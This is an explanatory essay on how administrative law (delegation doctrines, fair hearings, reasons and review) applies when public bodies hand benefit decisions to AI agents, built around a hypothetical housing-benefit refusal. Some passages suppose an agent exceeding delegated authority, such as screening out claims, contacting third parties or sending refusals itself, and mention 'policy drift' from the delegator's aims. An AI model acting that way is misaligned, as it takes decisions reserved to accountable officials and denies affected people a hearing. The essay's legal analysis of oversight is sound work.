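# What administrative law on automated decisions implies for delegating authority to AI agents

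## What the law asks of an official decision, and what an AI agent changes

Administrative law governs how public bodies use power over people. It covers who may decide whether someone gets a pension, a visa or a building permit, what procedure the decision-maker must follow, and how the person affected can challenge the result. Most of it developed around human officials. But governments have used software in these decisions for decades, and courts and legislatures have had to work out how the rules apply to an *automated decision*, meaning a decision that affects a person and that software makes or largely determines.

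The problem is harder with an *AI agent*, a general-purpose AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, databases and payment systems. An institution that delegates work to an agent is giving it something closer to a job than a calculation. The law has not settled which of the old requirements can govern such a system, or in what form, and offices now buying agents face that question in practice.

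### One refusal, four demands

Maria, an imagined tenant, applies to her city for housing benefit after losing half her working hours. Three weeks later, the city refuses her claim by letter because her household income is over the limit. Countries differ in how they phrase the legal requirements for such a decision and how strictly they enforce them, but almost all have these four: legal authority, a fair hearing, reasons, and review by someone else.

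Authority comes first because the other requirements matter only if the decision-maker had it. A statute gives the power to decide housing claims to a particular office, say the city's director of housing. The refusal is lawful only if it came from the director or someone entitled to act for the director (how far the power can be delegated is contested). It must also rest on a ground in the statute, so the city can't refuse Maria's claim because she was rude on the phone. The holder of the power must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a corporation that can hold duties and answer for them. Software is neither, so whatever it does has to count as the act of a legal person.

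Suppose the city reached its income figure by counting Maria's brother, who moved out in the spring. She could easily have corrected the mistake if she had known the city thought he still lived there. A fair hearing would have given her that chance, because it requires officials to tell people the case against them and listen with an open mind before deciding. Lawyers call this procedural fairness or, in the United States, due process. How extensive the hearing must be depends on the stakes. A letter and two weeks to reply may be enough for a small adjustment, while the loss of someone's whole income may require an oral hearing.

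The letter did give a reason, "Household income over the limit". This matches the file but doesn't help Maria, because it doesn't mention the brother. A proper statement of reasons sets out the facts and grounds for the decision, so that she can see what to dispute. This duty is less universal than the others. English and Australian common law impose no general duty to give reasons, and the obligation usually comes from a statute. A description of the mechanism that produced the decision doesn't count as a reason. Officials aren't expected to explain a refusal by describing their neurons, and a printout of source code wouldn't help Maria understand why she was refused.

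Last, somebody other than the decider has to be able to review the result, and the kind of review matters a great deal for Maria. In *judicial review*, a court checks whether the decision was lawful. In *merits review*, a new decision-maker, often a tribunal, decides the case afresh. If the director had some decent evidence that the brother lived in the flat, a court will usually leave that finding alone, even if the judge would have found otherwise. A tribunal on merits review can read the brother's new lease and grant the benefit. Even if Maria wins in court, the court will often just send the claim back to the city, which may lawfully refuse it again on better grounds. Caputo (2026) writes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when American judges do review the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible, not whether it was correct. Maria would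 do better with merits review, but the law doesn't offer it for every decision.

The distinction between rules and discretion matters for all four demands. An income limit is a rule, so once the facts are settled, there is one lawful answer. Suppose the same statute also lets the city pay the benefit to someone over the limit in cases of exceptional hardship. That clause gives the director *discretion*, a legal power to choose among lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. A director who turns down every hardship claim under a blanket policy acts unlawfully, because the statute requires the director to consider each one. The line between rule and discretion can also be blurry. Whether the brother "lives with" Maria if he sleeps on her sofa three nights a week is formally a question of fact under a fixed rule, but answering it takes judgement.

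### Three kinds of machine in the director's office

People use "the algorithm" and "AI" for systems that have very little in common legally. The simplest kind applies fixed rules. Programmers translate the statute into code, which takes Maria's income and returns a yes or no. Identical inputs give identical outputs, and an auditor can trace every step. Errors usually come from the translation. If a programmer misreads the income rule, the mistake repeats in every claim that depends on it, and individual claimants are unlikely to spot it.

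A statistical model instead learns patterns from past cases and gives Maria a score, such as the probability that her claim contains an error. The score is based on how the cases of people with similar records turned out, not on a rule in the statute. Offices often use such scores to choose whom to investigate, and someone else later issues any refusal, so the model's part in the outcome is easy to miss.

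The third kind of system is the agent. The US drugs regulator, the FDA, which offers agents to its staff, defines agentic AI as systems that achieve specific goals by planning, reasoning and carrying out multi-step actions. An agent told to process the new housing claims might open Maria's file, search the population register, find her brother's old address there, email the landlord to confirm it, run the income calculation, write the refusal and send it. Nobody would have programmed that sequence in advance. The agent may also use the other two kinds of system, the rule-based calculator for the arithmetic and the risk score to decide how closely to check the claim.

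Several features of this matter in law, and the most basic is probably that the task is open-ended. A lawyer can compare the calculator's code with the statute and determine whether the code stays within it. A lawyer can't check the instruction "Process the new claims" in the same way, because it doesn't specify which steps to take. It leaves open, for example, whether the email to the landlord was within the director's power to make inquiries or disclosed to a third party that Maria had applied for benefits.

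How the agent chooses to do its task mostly affects the hearing. It could have asked Maria about her brother, but it asked the landlord instead. The same income rule applied either way, but only asking Maria would have given her a chance to answer.

An agent's errors can take effect sooner because it can use tools. A scoring model's wrong number has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have stopped the payment by the time anyone notices the mistake. Some of the agent's steps, such as the email, are not "decisions" of the kind courts usually review, but Maria still has to live with the consequences.

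An agent can also produce different wording, and sometimes a different result, when it processes the same file twice. Human officials vary too, and the law allows a good deal of variation. But an agent's variation makes a decision harder to review, because running the agent again may not reproduce what happened in that case. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), administrators can trace an odd result from older technology such as a database step by step, while the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be hard to explain or repeat.

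An AI agent's underlying model can change while its name, login and instructions stay the same. If the vendor releases a new version overnight, the city's agent may decide the same case differently the next day, and the public is less likely to notice than if a new director of housing had arrived. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a test for when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. If an update met that test, the agency would owe the public some process, as it would for an ordinary rule change. This is a proposal for American law, not a description of it, but it identifies a gap that was smaller with fixed-rule software, where somebody had to write any change to the rule.

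### Public bodies and everyone else

If Maria's bank used the same agent to turn her down for a loan, most of the law described so far would not apply. That law binds public bodies because the state holds powers that nobody else has, and because Maria cannot take her claim to a competing city. Employers, banks and other private institutions have similar duties only where data protection, employment, consumer or contract law imposes them.

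Sometimes those laws come close to the four demands. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. A British employer has to follow a fair procedure before dismissing an employee who has served long enough to qualify for protection. The EU's data protection regulation restricts some fully automated decisions by both public and private bodies. But no general law places all four demands on private bodies, and coverage depends heavily on where a person lives. *United States* (Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, 2026) draws on a 2023 survey of state laws. The survey found that eleven states had laws against abusive data practices, some including a right to opt out, and that twelve had laws holding both state government and private AI developers to existing rules such as privacy law.

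No US federal statute defines an automated administrative decision or gives agencies a general legal basis for using AI, as Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman point out. Agencies are instead governed by executive orders and budget-office memoranda. These are binding, but a new president can revoke them, and the current president revoked his predecessor's main order on AI.

Public bodies buy much of their AI from private companies. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies say who built the system. A public body that buys software keeps its legal duties. If the city rents its agent from a company, the city still owes Maria a hearing and reasons, and it should have a contract that lets it find out what the agent did.

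### Adoption by late 2026

The United States publishes an annual inventory of federal agencies' AI uses, collected by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The 2025 edition, completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses and marks 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings puts the growth over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 count. Some of the rise reflects changes in reporting rather than in what agencies do. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 and told FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, that this was the reason.

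Fewer than a third of the 3,611 uses were in regular operation. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of OMB's file, finds 1,040 in deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired. Only 56 uses, at any stage, concerned benefits processing. The total covers every sort of AI, from chatbots to scientific models, so it can't serve as a count of agents. It also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it understates federal AI use.

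The high-impact label is also open to interpretation. It applies when AI serves as the "principal basis" for a consequential decision or action. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, calling that definition "extremely narrow". Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not, often because AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In Maria's case, if an agent drafts the refusal and an officer signs it after thirty seconds, the city could easily conclude in good faith that the draft was not the principal basis. Agencies report an established appeal process for just 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and give no information for 317, which is not reassuring, although a blank field doesn't prove that no appeal exists.

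Documented agents are fewer and more limited. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a tool called Class ACT assigns trademark applications to classes and adds the codes that make them searchable. USPTO (2026) advertised a cut in processing time from five months to five minutes and noted that staff still review the output. USPTO's later notice, *Head of the class*, reports that the tool has analysed 250,000 applications. The office calls it an agent, but it does one narrow job and is far from the general-purpose system that worries lawyers. The FDA made its agents available to all employees in December 2025. They cover a wider range of work, including pre-market reviews and inspections, and staff use them voluntarily.

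Ukraine has gone further in letting an agent deal with citizens directly. In *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced that people can ask the agent for a residency certificate in a chat and receive it within minutes. The service is in open beta and runs on Google's Gemini, so switching to a newer Gemini would change the system behind a state service. Issuing certificates follows fixed rules, however, and according to the agencies' descriptions, no agent in any of these deployments refuses anyone a benefit.

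Many other government projects are still plans or pilots. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported that the United Arab Emirates signed up 17 partners in November 2026 for a programme that aims to transform half of government operations within two years. Britain's technology department chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with employment. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* gives late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout of its agents. The OECD (2025) studied 200 government uses of AI and found many still in their pilot phase. The housing claim is also hypothetical, since Ommundsen (2026), introducing a World Economic Forum framework for agents in government, asks readers to picture a citizen applying for housing benefits.

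Staff shortages may lead agencies to let AI act without human review sooner than any strategy does. In July 2026, officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which handles benefit claims on a huge scale, said that AI would not replace human claims processors. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also reports a congresswoman's statement that some of the department's employees see the technology producing incorrect information. Three months later, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and to run alone only under continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in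 the loop.

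## The rules against passing public power to others

If the city's director of housing hands claims like Maria's to an agent, the obvious objection is that the director had no right to give that power away. Three bodies of law could support that objection, and people often confuse them, partly because American lawyers use "nondelegation" loosely. Constitutional law limits what a legislature may leave to the executive. Administrative law limits what an official may pass on to someone else. A third doctrine, developed mainly in American cases, limits what private bodies may decide on the government's behalf. An arrangement can satisfy one and still break another.

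### What Congress may leave to an agency

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the *non-delegation doctrine* stops Congress from giving that power to others. No clause states the doctrine, but the Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* traces it to the Constitution's structure. The doctrine is meant to keep the main policy choices with elected officials. But no legislature can set every telephone charge, so courts need a way to tell making law from carrying it out. In *J.W. Hampton* (1928), a tariff case, the Supreme Court adopted the test it still uses. Congress may give an agency discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, which in practice means a general policy and some boundaries.

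This test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the latest case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. Only two statutes have failed, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products and gave no criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with hardly any guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. So a statute breaks the rule only if it grants power with almost no policy or limits.

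That latest case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), gave the justices a chance to tighten the test. American telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the rate, and for the first quarter of 2022 it chose 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. The statute requires only that the money be "sufficient" for the programme. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that this was a tax and that Congress had to cap it with a number or a fixed rate.

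The Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, because the statute also describes who should benefit and which services the fund may pay for. The majority thought a numerical cap would be a poor test of whether Congress had kept control, because a statute with a huge cap and no other guidance would pass while a tightly drawn one without a number would fail. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, objected that an executive agency could now decide for itself how much tax to collect.

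Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and added that the acceptable amount of discretion shrinks as the power grows. He also thought that other recent rulings had already eased many of the worries about broad delegations. One reason is the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts presume that Congress has not authorised an agency to issue rules of great political and economic significance unless the statute clearly says so. An agency that bases a vast new programme on an old, vague clause will therefore probably lose. But the doctrine only governs how courts read statutes, so Congress can still grant the power by writing a clearer one.

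Neither doctrine would help Maria much, even if her claim arose under a federal statute. An income limit and a hardship clause provide far more guidance than the Court requires. The intelligible-principle test also concerns the guidance a statute gives the agency, not whether a clerk or a computer applies it. The major questions doctrine might matter more if an agency moved its entire caseload to software under a law that never mentions machines. A challenger could argue that Congress must approve a change of that size. That argument might succeed, but the doctrine concerns major rules, and a new way of processing claims may not count as one. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) borrows both doctrines as models for what people should hand to AI systems, as a design idea rather than a claim about what courts would enforce.

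### What an official may pass on

The rule that applies more directly to the director is an old maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate." When a legislature names a decision-maker, it has presumably chosen that office for its expertise or standing, or because somebody can hold it responsible. That choice would be pointless if the director could give the hardship claims to anyone. Whether *sub-delegation*, passing on a delegated power, is lawful depends mostly on the statute. A court looks for words or context showing that the legislature accepted that someone else might decide, and if it finds none, the decision is invalid.

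A large ministry could not function if the maxim were applied strictly. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona* (1943), after the government requisitioned a company's factory during the war. The textbook chapter *The grounds of challenge* explains that the statute gave this power to the First Commissioner of Works, a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision. The company argued that this made the order void.

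It lost. Lord Greene, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that statutes give ministers far more functions than they could perform themselves. Responsible officials in the department normally act for them, and public business could not continue otherwise. Constitutionally, an official's decision is the minister's decision, and the minister must answer for it in Parliament. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it competently would have to answer for that too.

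English lawyers don't regard this as an exception to the maxim, because they don't regard it as delegation at all. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* cites the standard textbook, Wade and Forsyth, for the point, and Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, describes the official as the minister's "alter ego". The official acquires no separate power to decide. The *Carltona principle* treats the official and the minister as one person, and it's unclear whether a program and a person can be treated that way.

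The principle also does not apply when Parliament wanted the minister to decide personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court concluded that the Secretary of State had to personally make decisions under a 1970s power to detain people in Northern Ireland without trial, partly because someone might lose their liberty indefinitely. Courts have not always agreed that the importance of a decision affects whether the minister must make it. Daly notes in *Escape from Carltona?* that an earlier English case had cast doubt on this.

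An Australian case is more useful for thinking about agents. The immigration minister had a personal power to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the migrant. In *Davis* (2023), Daly explains, two people asked the minister to use it, but departmental officials screened out their requests before the minister saw them. The High Court of Australia held that the officials had exceeded their authority, because they had made a judgement that the statute reserved for the minister. If an agent ranks the hardship claims and the director reads only the top fifty, the agent has in effect refused the rest, even though offices often describe such work as sorting or prioritising.

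There is a case for counting software as one of Lord Greene's responsible officials, although Illingworth argues that the *Carltona* doctrine can't cope with decisions that algorithms make or help to make. Lord Greene's argument from necessity applies at least as well to a department with millions of claims and too few staff, and a minister can answer in Parliament for a bad computer system as well as for a bad civil servant. Lord Greene's remark about junior officials also suggests testing whether the minister could reasonably expect the system to handle this kind of matter competently. But the *Carltona* judgment describes people who hold posts in a department, and an Australian court held in *Pintarich* (2018) that a decision requires somebody's mental process.

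Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, offers a historical reason for the difficulty. English public law developed without a concept of the state as a legal actor, so courts controlled government by controlling individual officials. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025) sees some hope because courts have already adapted these principles to large bureaucracies, and he regards automation as partly an extension of bureaucracy, though he thinks adapting them will be harder this time.

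### Subordinates and outsiders

American courts handle the same problem with two presumptions. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls finding the law on sub-delegation a "confusing mess" as a law clerk and credits the opinion in *U.S. Telecom v. FCC* with clarifying it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided that case in 2004.

A statute required the FCC to determine which parts of their networks the established local telephone companies had to share with competitors. The FCC found that competitors serving homes and small businesses needed access to those companies' switches nationwide. It worried that this finding was too broad, so it let state commissions make exceptions market by market. The commissions could define the markets almost as they pleased. Anyone unhappy with a commission's decision could ask the FCC for a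 ruling, but had no assurance of getting one.

The court struck the scheme down. A federal agency may pass decisions to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but it may pass them to outsiders only if there is affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. When the FCC pointed out that the statute didn't forbid the arrangement, the court replied that silence gives an agency no new power. The rule applied even though the outsiders were state governments and not private firms.

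The court gave two reasons for treating outsiders differently from subordinates. The agency clearly remains responsible for a subordinate's decision, but the public may not know whom to hold accountable for an outsider's. Outsiders are also more likely to pursue their own aims, a risk the court called "policy drift". Both concerns are also common in writing about AI alignment.

Outsiders may still help an agency in three ways. The agency can make its approval depend on theirs where the connection is reasonable, as when a federal seashore required drivers to get a permit from the neighbouring town. It can use them to gather facts, as when an agency hired a contractor to survey treatment centres but kept the final say on certifying them. It can also take their advice, but it must make the decision itself and not merely "rubber-stamp" theirs, which requires more than a vague claim to have the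 last word.

By this standard, Maria's agent does several legally different things. Looking up her brother's old address is fact gathering. Concluding that a man who sleeps on her sofa three nights a week "lives with" her applies the legal standard to the facts, which is much closer to what the state commissions did. Drafting a refusal is advice if an officer then really decides. If the agent sends the letter itself, it is hard to see how the city could call that advice.

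### What private bodies may decide

Most AI vendors are private companies, so a third line of American cases is relevant. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private persons power over others whose interests were often opposed to theirs. The rule is meant to stop people from using legal authority to govern their rivals and neighbours.

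Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The test that emerged is whether the private body works under the agency's authority and the agency keeps the power to decide. An arrangement fails this test if the private body can bind people without the agency's approval.

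In *Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to the telephone fund, which a private non-profit company administers, and concluded that the FCC was in control. The company estimates the fund's costs for each quarter, adds up the telephone companies' revenue forecasts, and sends the results to the FCC 30 to 60 days before the quarter begins. The FCC can revise the figures before it publishes the rate. The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews its actions afresh if someone complains. The company may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC what to do if a rule is unclear.

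The challengers replied that the FCC approved nearly everything the company recommended. The Court thought this irrelevant because the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, since the two bodies may settle problems informally beforehand, or the company's task may be so narrow that there is little to dispute.

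The Court's view in *Consumers' Research* is rather different from the D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber stamps in *U.S. Telecom*, but the earlier case concerned what a statute allowed and the later one what the Constitution allows. If an officer approves each of an agent's drafts in thirty seconds, that might well satisfy the constitutional rule on private bodies, yet the office could still be accused of not making the decision its statute assigns to it. The Court's innocent explanations for frequent approval would also be harder to offer for an open-ended agent than for a company that adds up forecasts.

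Not everyone accepts that private recipients need a separate rule. Justice Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution's text provides any basis for one. The Reason Foundation's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, a brief in the case, argued that the limit should depend on how much power the government gives away, not on who gets it. On its account, the people running the company wielded so much federal power that they were government officers, and nobody had appointed them as the Constitution requires. Applied to software, this argument has an odd result, because if an AI agent wielded the same power, there would be nobody to appoint.

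### A model that somebody else supplies and updates

Suppose the city rents its agent from a vendor. The vendor has never heard of Maria and doesn't decide her claim, so the city has delegated nothing to it in the ordinary sense. The arrangement also lacks the worst feature of *Carter Coal*, because the vendor isn't her competitor, though a vendor whose fee rose with each refusal would come closer. On this view, the city has bought a product, much as it buys spreadsheet software.

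But the vendor's choices can affect a great many refusals. The vendor decides how to train the model and what it does when instructions are vague, and an update could tighten the reading of "lives with" without anyone at the city choosing that. By comparison, the FCC's company shows the agency its figures weeks in advance and has to stop and ask when a rule is unclear. A city that accepts automatic updates may learn of a change only from complaints, and its agent will often settle an unclear rule itself unless someone has designed it to stop and ask.

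A city could bring its arrangement closer to the one the Court approved by freezing the model version, testing each update on old claims before accepting it, and requiring the agent to refer unclear questions to an officer. Caputo's proposed change-of-model trigger would add a duty towards the public. The reasons behind the private-delegation cases support these measures, but the cases do not directly require them, because they concern bodies that recommend or decide rather than suppliers of tools.

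Automatic approval after a deadline is another weak point. The telephone rate counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The challengers called this approval by silence, but the Court disagreed because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate before the 14 days began. That reasoning would not apply to a system that issues Maria's refusal automatically unless an officer objects within a day, because nobody would have considered the refusal beforehand.

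### Somebody to blame

These rules have different sources, but they all depend on a recipient that can answer for what it does. When Congress gives power to an agency, legislators can question the agency's head and courts can order the head to obey the statute. Under *Carltona* the minister answers in Parliament, and in *U.S. Telecom* the presumption in favour of delegation covers subordinates because responsibility stays with the agency. Even the private company in *Consumers' Research* had a board, a budget and a set of rules that the FCC could enforce.

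The latest American statement of the idea is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, although the statute let him do so only for specific kinds of misconduct or failure. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the President must be able to remove officers who exercise his power, so that they stay accountable to him and he to the voters, who should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

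*Slaughter* concerns officers, and reading it as a ruling on software would be a stretch. Its logic also doesn't clearly count against agents. The government can switch an agent off within hours, without severance pay or a lawsuit, so in that sense an agent is easier to remove than any commissioner. But the threat of dismissal is meant to influence officials before they act, and the public is meant to learn something from seeing who lost the job. Switching off a model serves neither purpose, and it leaves open whether the fault lay with the vendor that updated the model, the official who bought it or the officer who wrote its instructions.

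Some of the reasons behind the old rules also apply to AI agents. Policy drift, for example, may be easier to detect in software, because a city can test an agent on a thousand old claims before giving it a new one, which it could hardly ask of a new director. That helps the city supervise the agent, but it doesn't make the agent able to bear responsibility.

A court applying these rules to Maria's refusal would therefore have to choose between two awkward positions. It could treat the agent as a recipient of the director's power, but the agent is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body, so the refusal would probably be invalid. The same reasoning would cast doubt on the simple benefit calculators that governments have used for decades. Or the court could hold that the power never left the director, in which case the rules on delegation would not limit how much the agent decides.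 Some legislatures have taken the second position through deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official.

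## The view that software is a tool of the office

The simplest way to argue that the director of housing never delegated any power is to treat the agent as office equipment. A director who adds up Maria's income on a calculator hasn't delegated anything to the calculator. Some lawyers think the same is true of far more complicated software, as long as the office chose it, tested it and takes responsibility for its results.

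Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, is a leading defender of this view. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr 2017) concludes that existing law comfortably allows US federal agencies to use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, to decide individual cases and even to choose between possible rules. Coglianese and Lehr saw no legal doctrine that rules automation out in advance, though they did not want agencies to automate everything.

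This view is appealing partly because government offices have always had help. An agency that proposes a rule has to consider the public's comments, which may number in the thousands. As GovExec (2026) reports, Coglianese told a panel that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort them by category, a job that language software now does quickly and rather well. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to categorise comments. If the contractors weren't exercising the agency's power when they sorted comments, it is hard to see why software doing the same work would be.

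### The officials it would replace

The positive case for this view starts with the flaws in human decision-making. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) lists fatigue, failing memory, racial and gender bias, and the tendency to favour information that confirms existing beliefs. Groups often make these errors worse. The results of American disability claims differ markedly between officials, and judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race.

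Software has done well in some comparisons. Coglianese and Lai cite research estimating that algorithms could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. Another study suggested that environmental inspectors could find as many as 600% more violators of water pollution rules if an algorithm chose the sites. Both figures are estimates of what would happen if officials adopted the tools, not results from actual use. Coglianese and Lai also think that one shared algorithm may be easier to correct than the habits of a large workforce, though its mistakes also affect more people.

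Coglianese and Lai (2022) write in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that the relevant question is "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". This is a fair challenge to critics who compare real software with an ideal official. Maria's alternative to the agent may be a tired clerk with two hundred files. But comparing accuracy can't settle who is entitled to decide. A retired judge who was better at deciding housing claims than the director would still have no authority to refuse one. So the view also needs an answer to the legal objections.

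### Delegation, hearings and reasons

Coglianese and Lehr base their argument about delegation on the need to give machine-learning software an *objective function*, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. A housing office might tell the software to minimise wrong decisions, counting a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Coglianese and Lehr argue that if the "public interest" counts as an intelligible principle, a goal precise enough for a computer must count too.

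Coglianese and Lehr also distinguish software from the coal producers in *Carter Coal*, who had interests of their own. Officials set an algorithm's goal, and they can reject its output, change its settings or switch it off. Much of what an algorithm does is measurement. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court let the FCC rely on a private company's measurements of local radio markets because the FCC still decided whether a merger of stations served the public interest. In their view, an agency that uses machine learning delegates no more than food safety officials do when they use a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish.

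The same reasoning covers a statute that gives a power to "the Secretary". Secretaries rely on thermometers and junior staff, but they keep their power because they must endorse the result or can override it. In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr added that courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a court would now decide for itself whether the statute lets software make the decision.

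The due process objection is that people are owed a hearing before a human. Coglianese and Lehr answer it with *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits after a review on paper, with no prior hearing. Courts applying *Mathews* weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the cost to the government. An accurate, inexpensive system does well on this test. An agency can estimate accuracy in advance by running the software on past cases and counting wrong refusals and approvals.

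The case law gives only a rough idea of how accurate automated decisions must be. In *Mathews*, the Court accepted a process in which appeals had reversed 3.3% of decisions. Courts have found error rates of about 50% unacceptable, but there is no clear line in between, and judges have called 18.96% slight and 11.67% high. Reversal rates also leave out people who were wrongly refused and never appealed, so they aren't directly comparable to an algorithm's measured error rate. Coglianese and Lehr suggest a delay between the software's prediction and any loss of benefits, during which people could ask for a hearing. The requests would help those individuals, and the agency could also learn from them how often its software was wrong.

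Coglianese and Lehr concede two difficulties. First, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) might still rule out machine learning for state welfare, because the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. Maria is only applying, so *Goldberg* may not help her, but it could apply to a city whose agent stopped existing payments. Second, few claimants could challenge a statistical model, even with a lawyer. Coglianese and Lehr would have experts examine the design before the agency uses it. That might catch a badly built model, but the city still wouldn't learn from it that Maria's brother has moved out.

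Their answer on reasons seems to me the weakest of the three, at least for individual claims.

An agency would disclose the software's objective, its method and the data it uses. American judges usually defer to agencies on complicated models, although one appeals court said in 1981 that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese and Lai add that human officials' reasoning is opaque too. But the deference cases mostly concern general rules and scientific predictions. A letter describing how the city designed its software would help Maria no more than the explanation "Household income over the limit" did.

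### Writing the view into a statute

Australia's parliament has repeatedly written into law the idea that a machine's decision belongs to the office. Since 2001, its social security law has allowed the head of the department to "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions, in areas including migration, aged care and veterans' benefits. Parliament added them one at a time, and they differ in whether they cover only specified decisions or any administrative action under an Act, and in whether they include safeguards.

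These laws typically work through a deeming provision. If Maria's housing statute had one and the director arranged for a program to decide claims, the law would treat the program's refusal of her claim as the director's own decision. Nobody would have to show that the director had thought about Maria or had heard of her, so the refusal would count as a decision without the mental process that the court in *Pintarich* required. This would also help Maria, because she would have a decision to challenge and the office would have to defend it.

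Deeming settles whose decision it is, but it doesn't make the decision lawful. If the program counted a brother who had moved out, the refusal is as wrong as if the director had made the same mistake by hand. The Attorney-General's Department states that administrative law applies whether a person or a machine decides. Some statutes let an official substitute a new decision for the computer's, so the office can correct an error without waiting for an appeal.

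The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, updated its advice to departments in March 2026. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes a decision under legislation. It also requires the law to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister or a senior official such as the head of the department. The list of usual nominees also includes "the entity itself" where a body has its own legal personality, even though such a body is not a natural person.

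Legislatures don't pass laws to let inspectors use thermometers, so the demand for express authority fits badly with treating software as the same kind of tool. Australian practice accepts that a machine's decision can count as the office's own, but only after the legislature has agreed to the arrangement. Coglianese and Lehr thought an American agency could often go ahead under a statute that doesn't mention machines. The Australian position seems safer for an office buying an AI agent, since a court that disagreed with the office's reading of such a statute could undo thousands of decisions.

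The requirement has a gap, though, because it applies when the system makes a decision but not when it recommends one. The Attorney-General's Department describes a process in which a human signs a computer's recommended decision without significant analysis of their own. An office could therefore avoid asking parliament for authority by having an officer sign whatever the agent drafts. The department recognises this problem and suggests that automation with a large enough effect on the outcome may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

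Australia has been slow to legislate generally on automated decisions. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would create a mandatory framework. She noted in her announcement that Australia still had none.

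### When nobody has fixed the goal

Most of the systems covered by the Australian provisions apply simple rules, such as a formula for a payment. Coglianese and Lehr wrote about statistical models with a measurable objective. An agent told to "process the new claims fairly" has neither a simple rule to apply nor a measurable objective. Coglianese and Lai list a clear and precise goal among the preconditions for machine learning, and warn that fairness and reasonableness are too vague unless somebody defines them mathematically. They advise offices that can't meet the preconditions not to automate.

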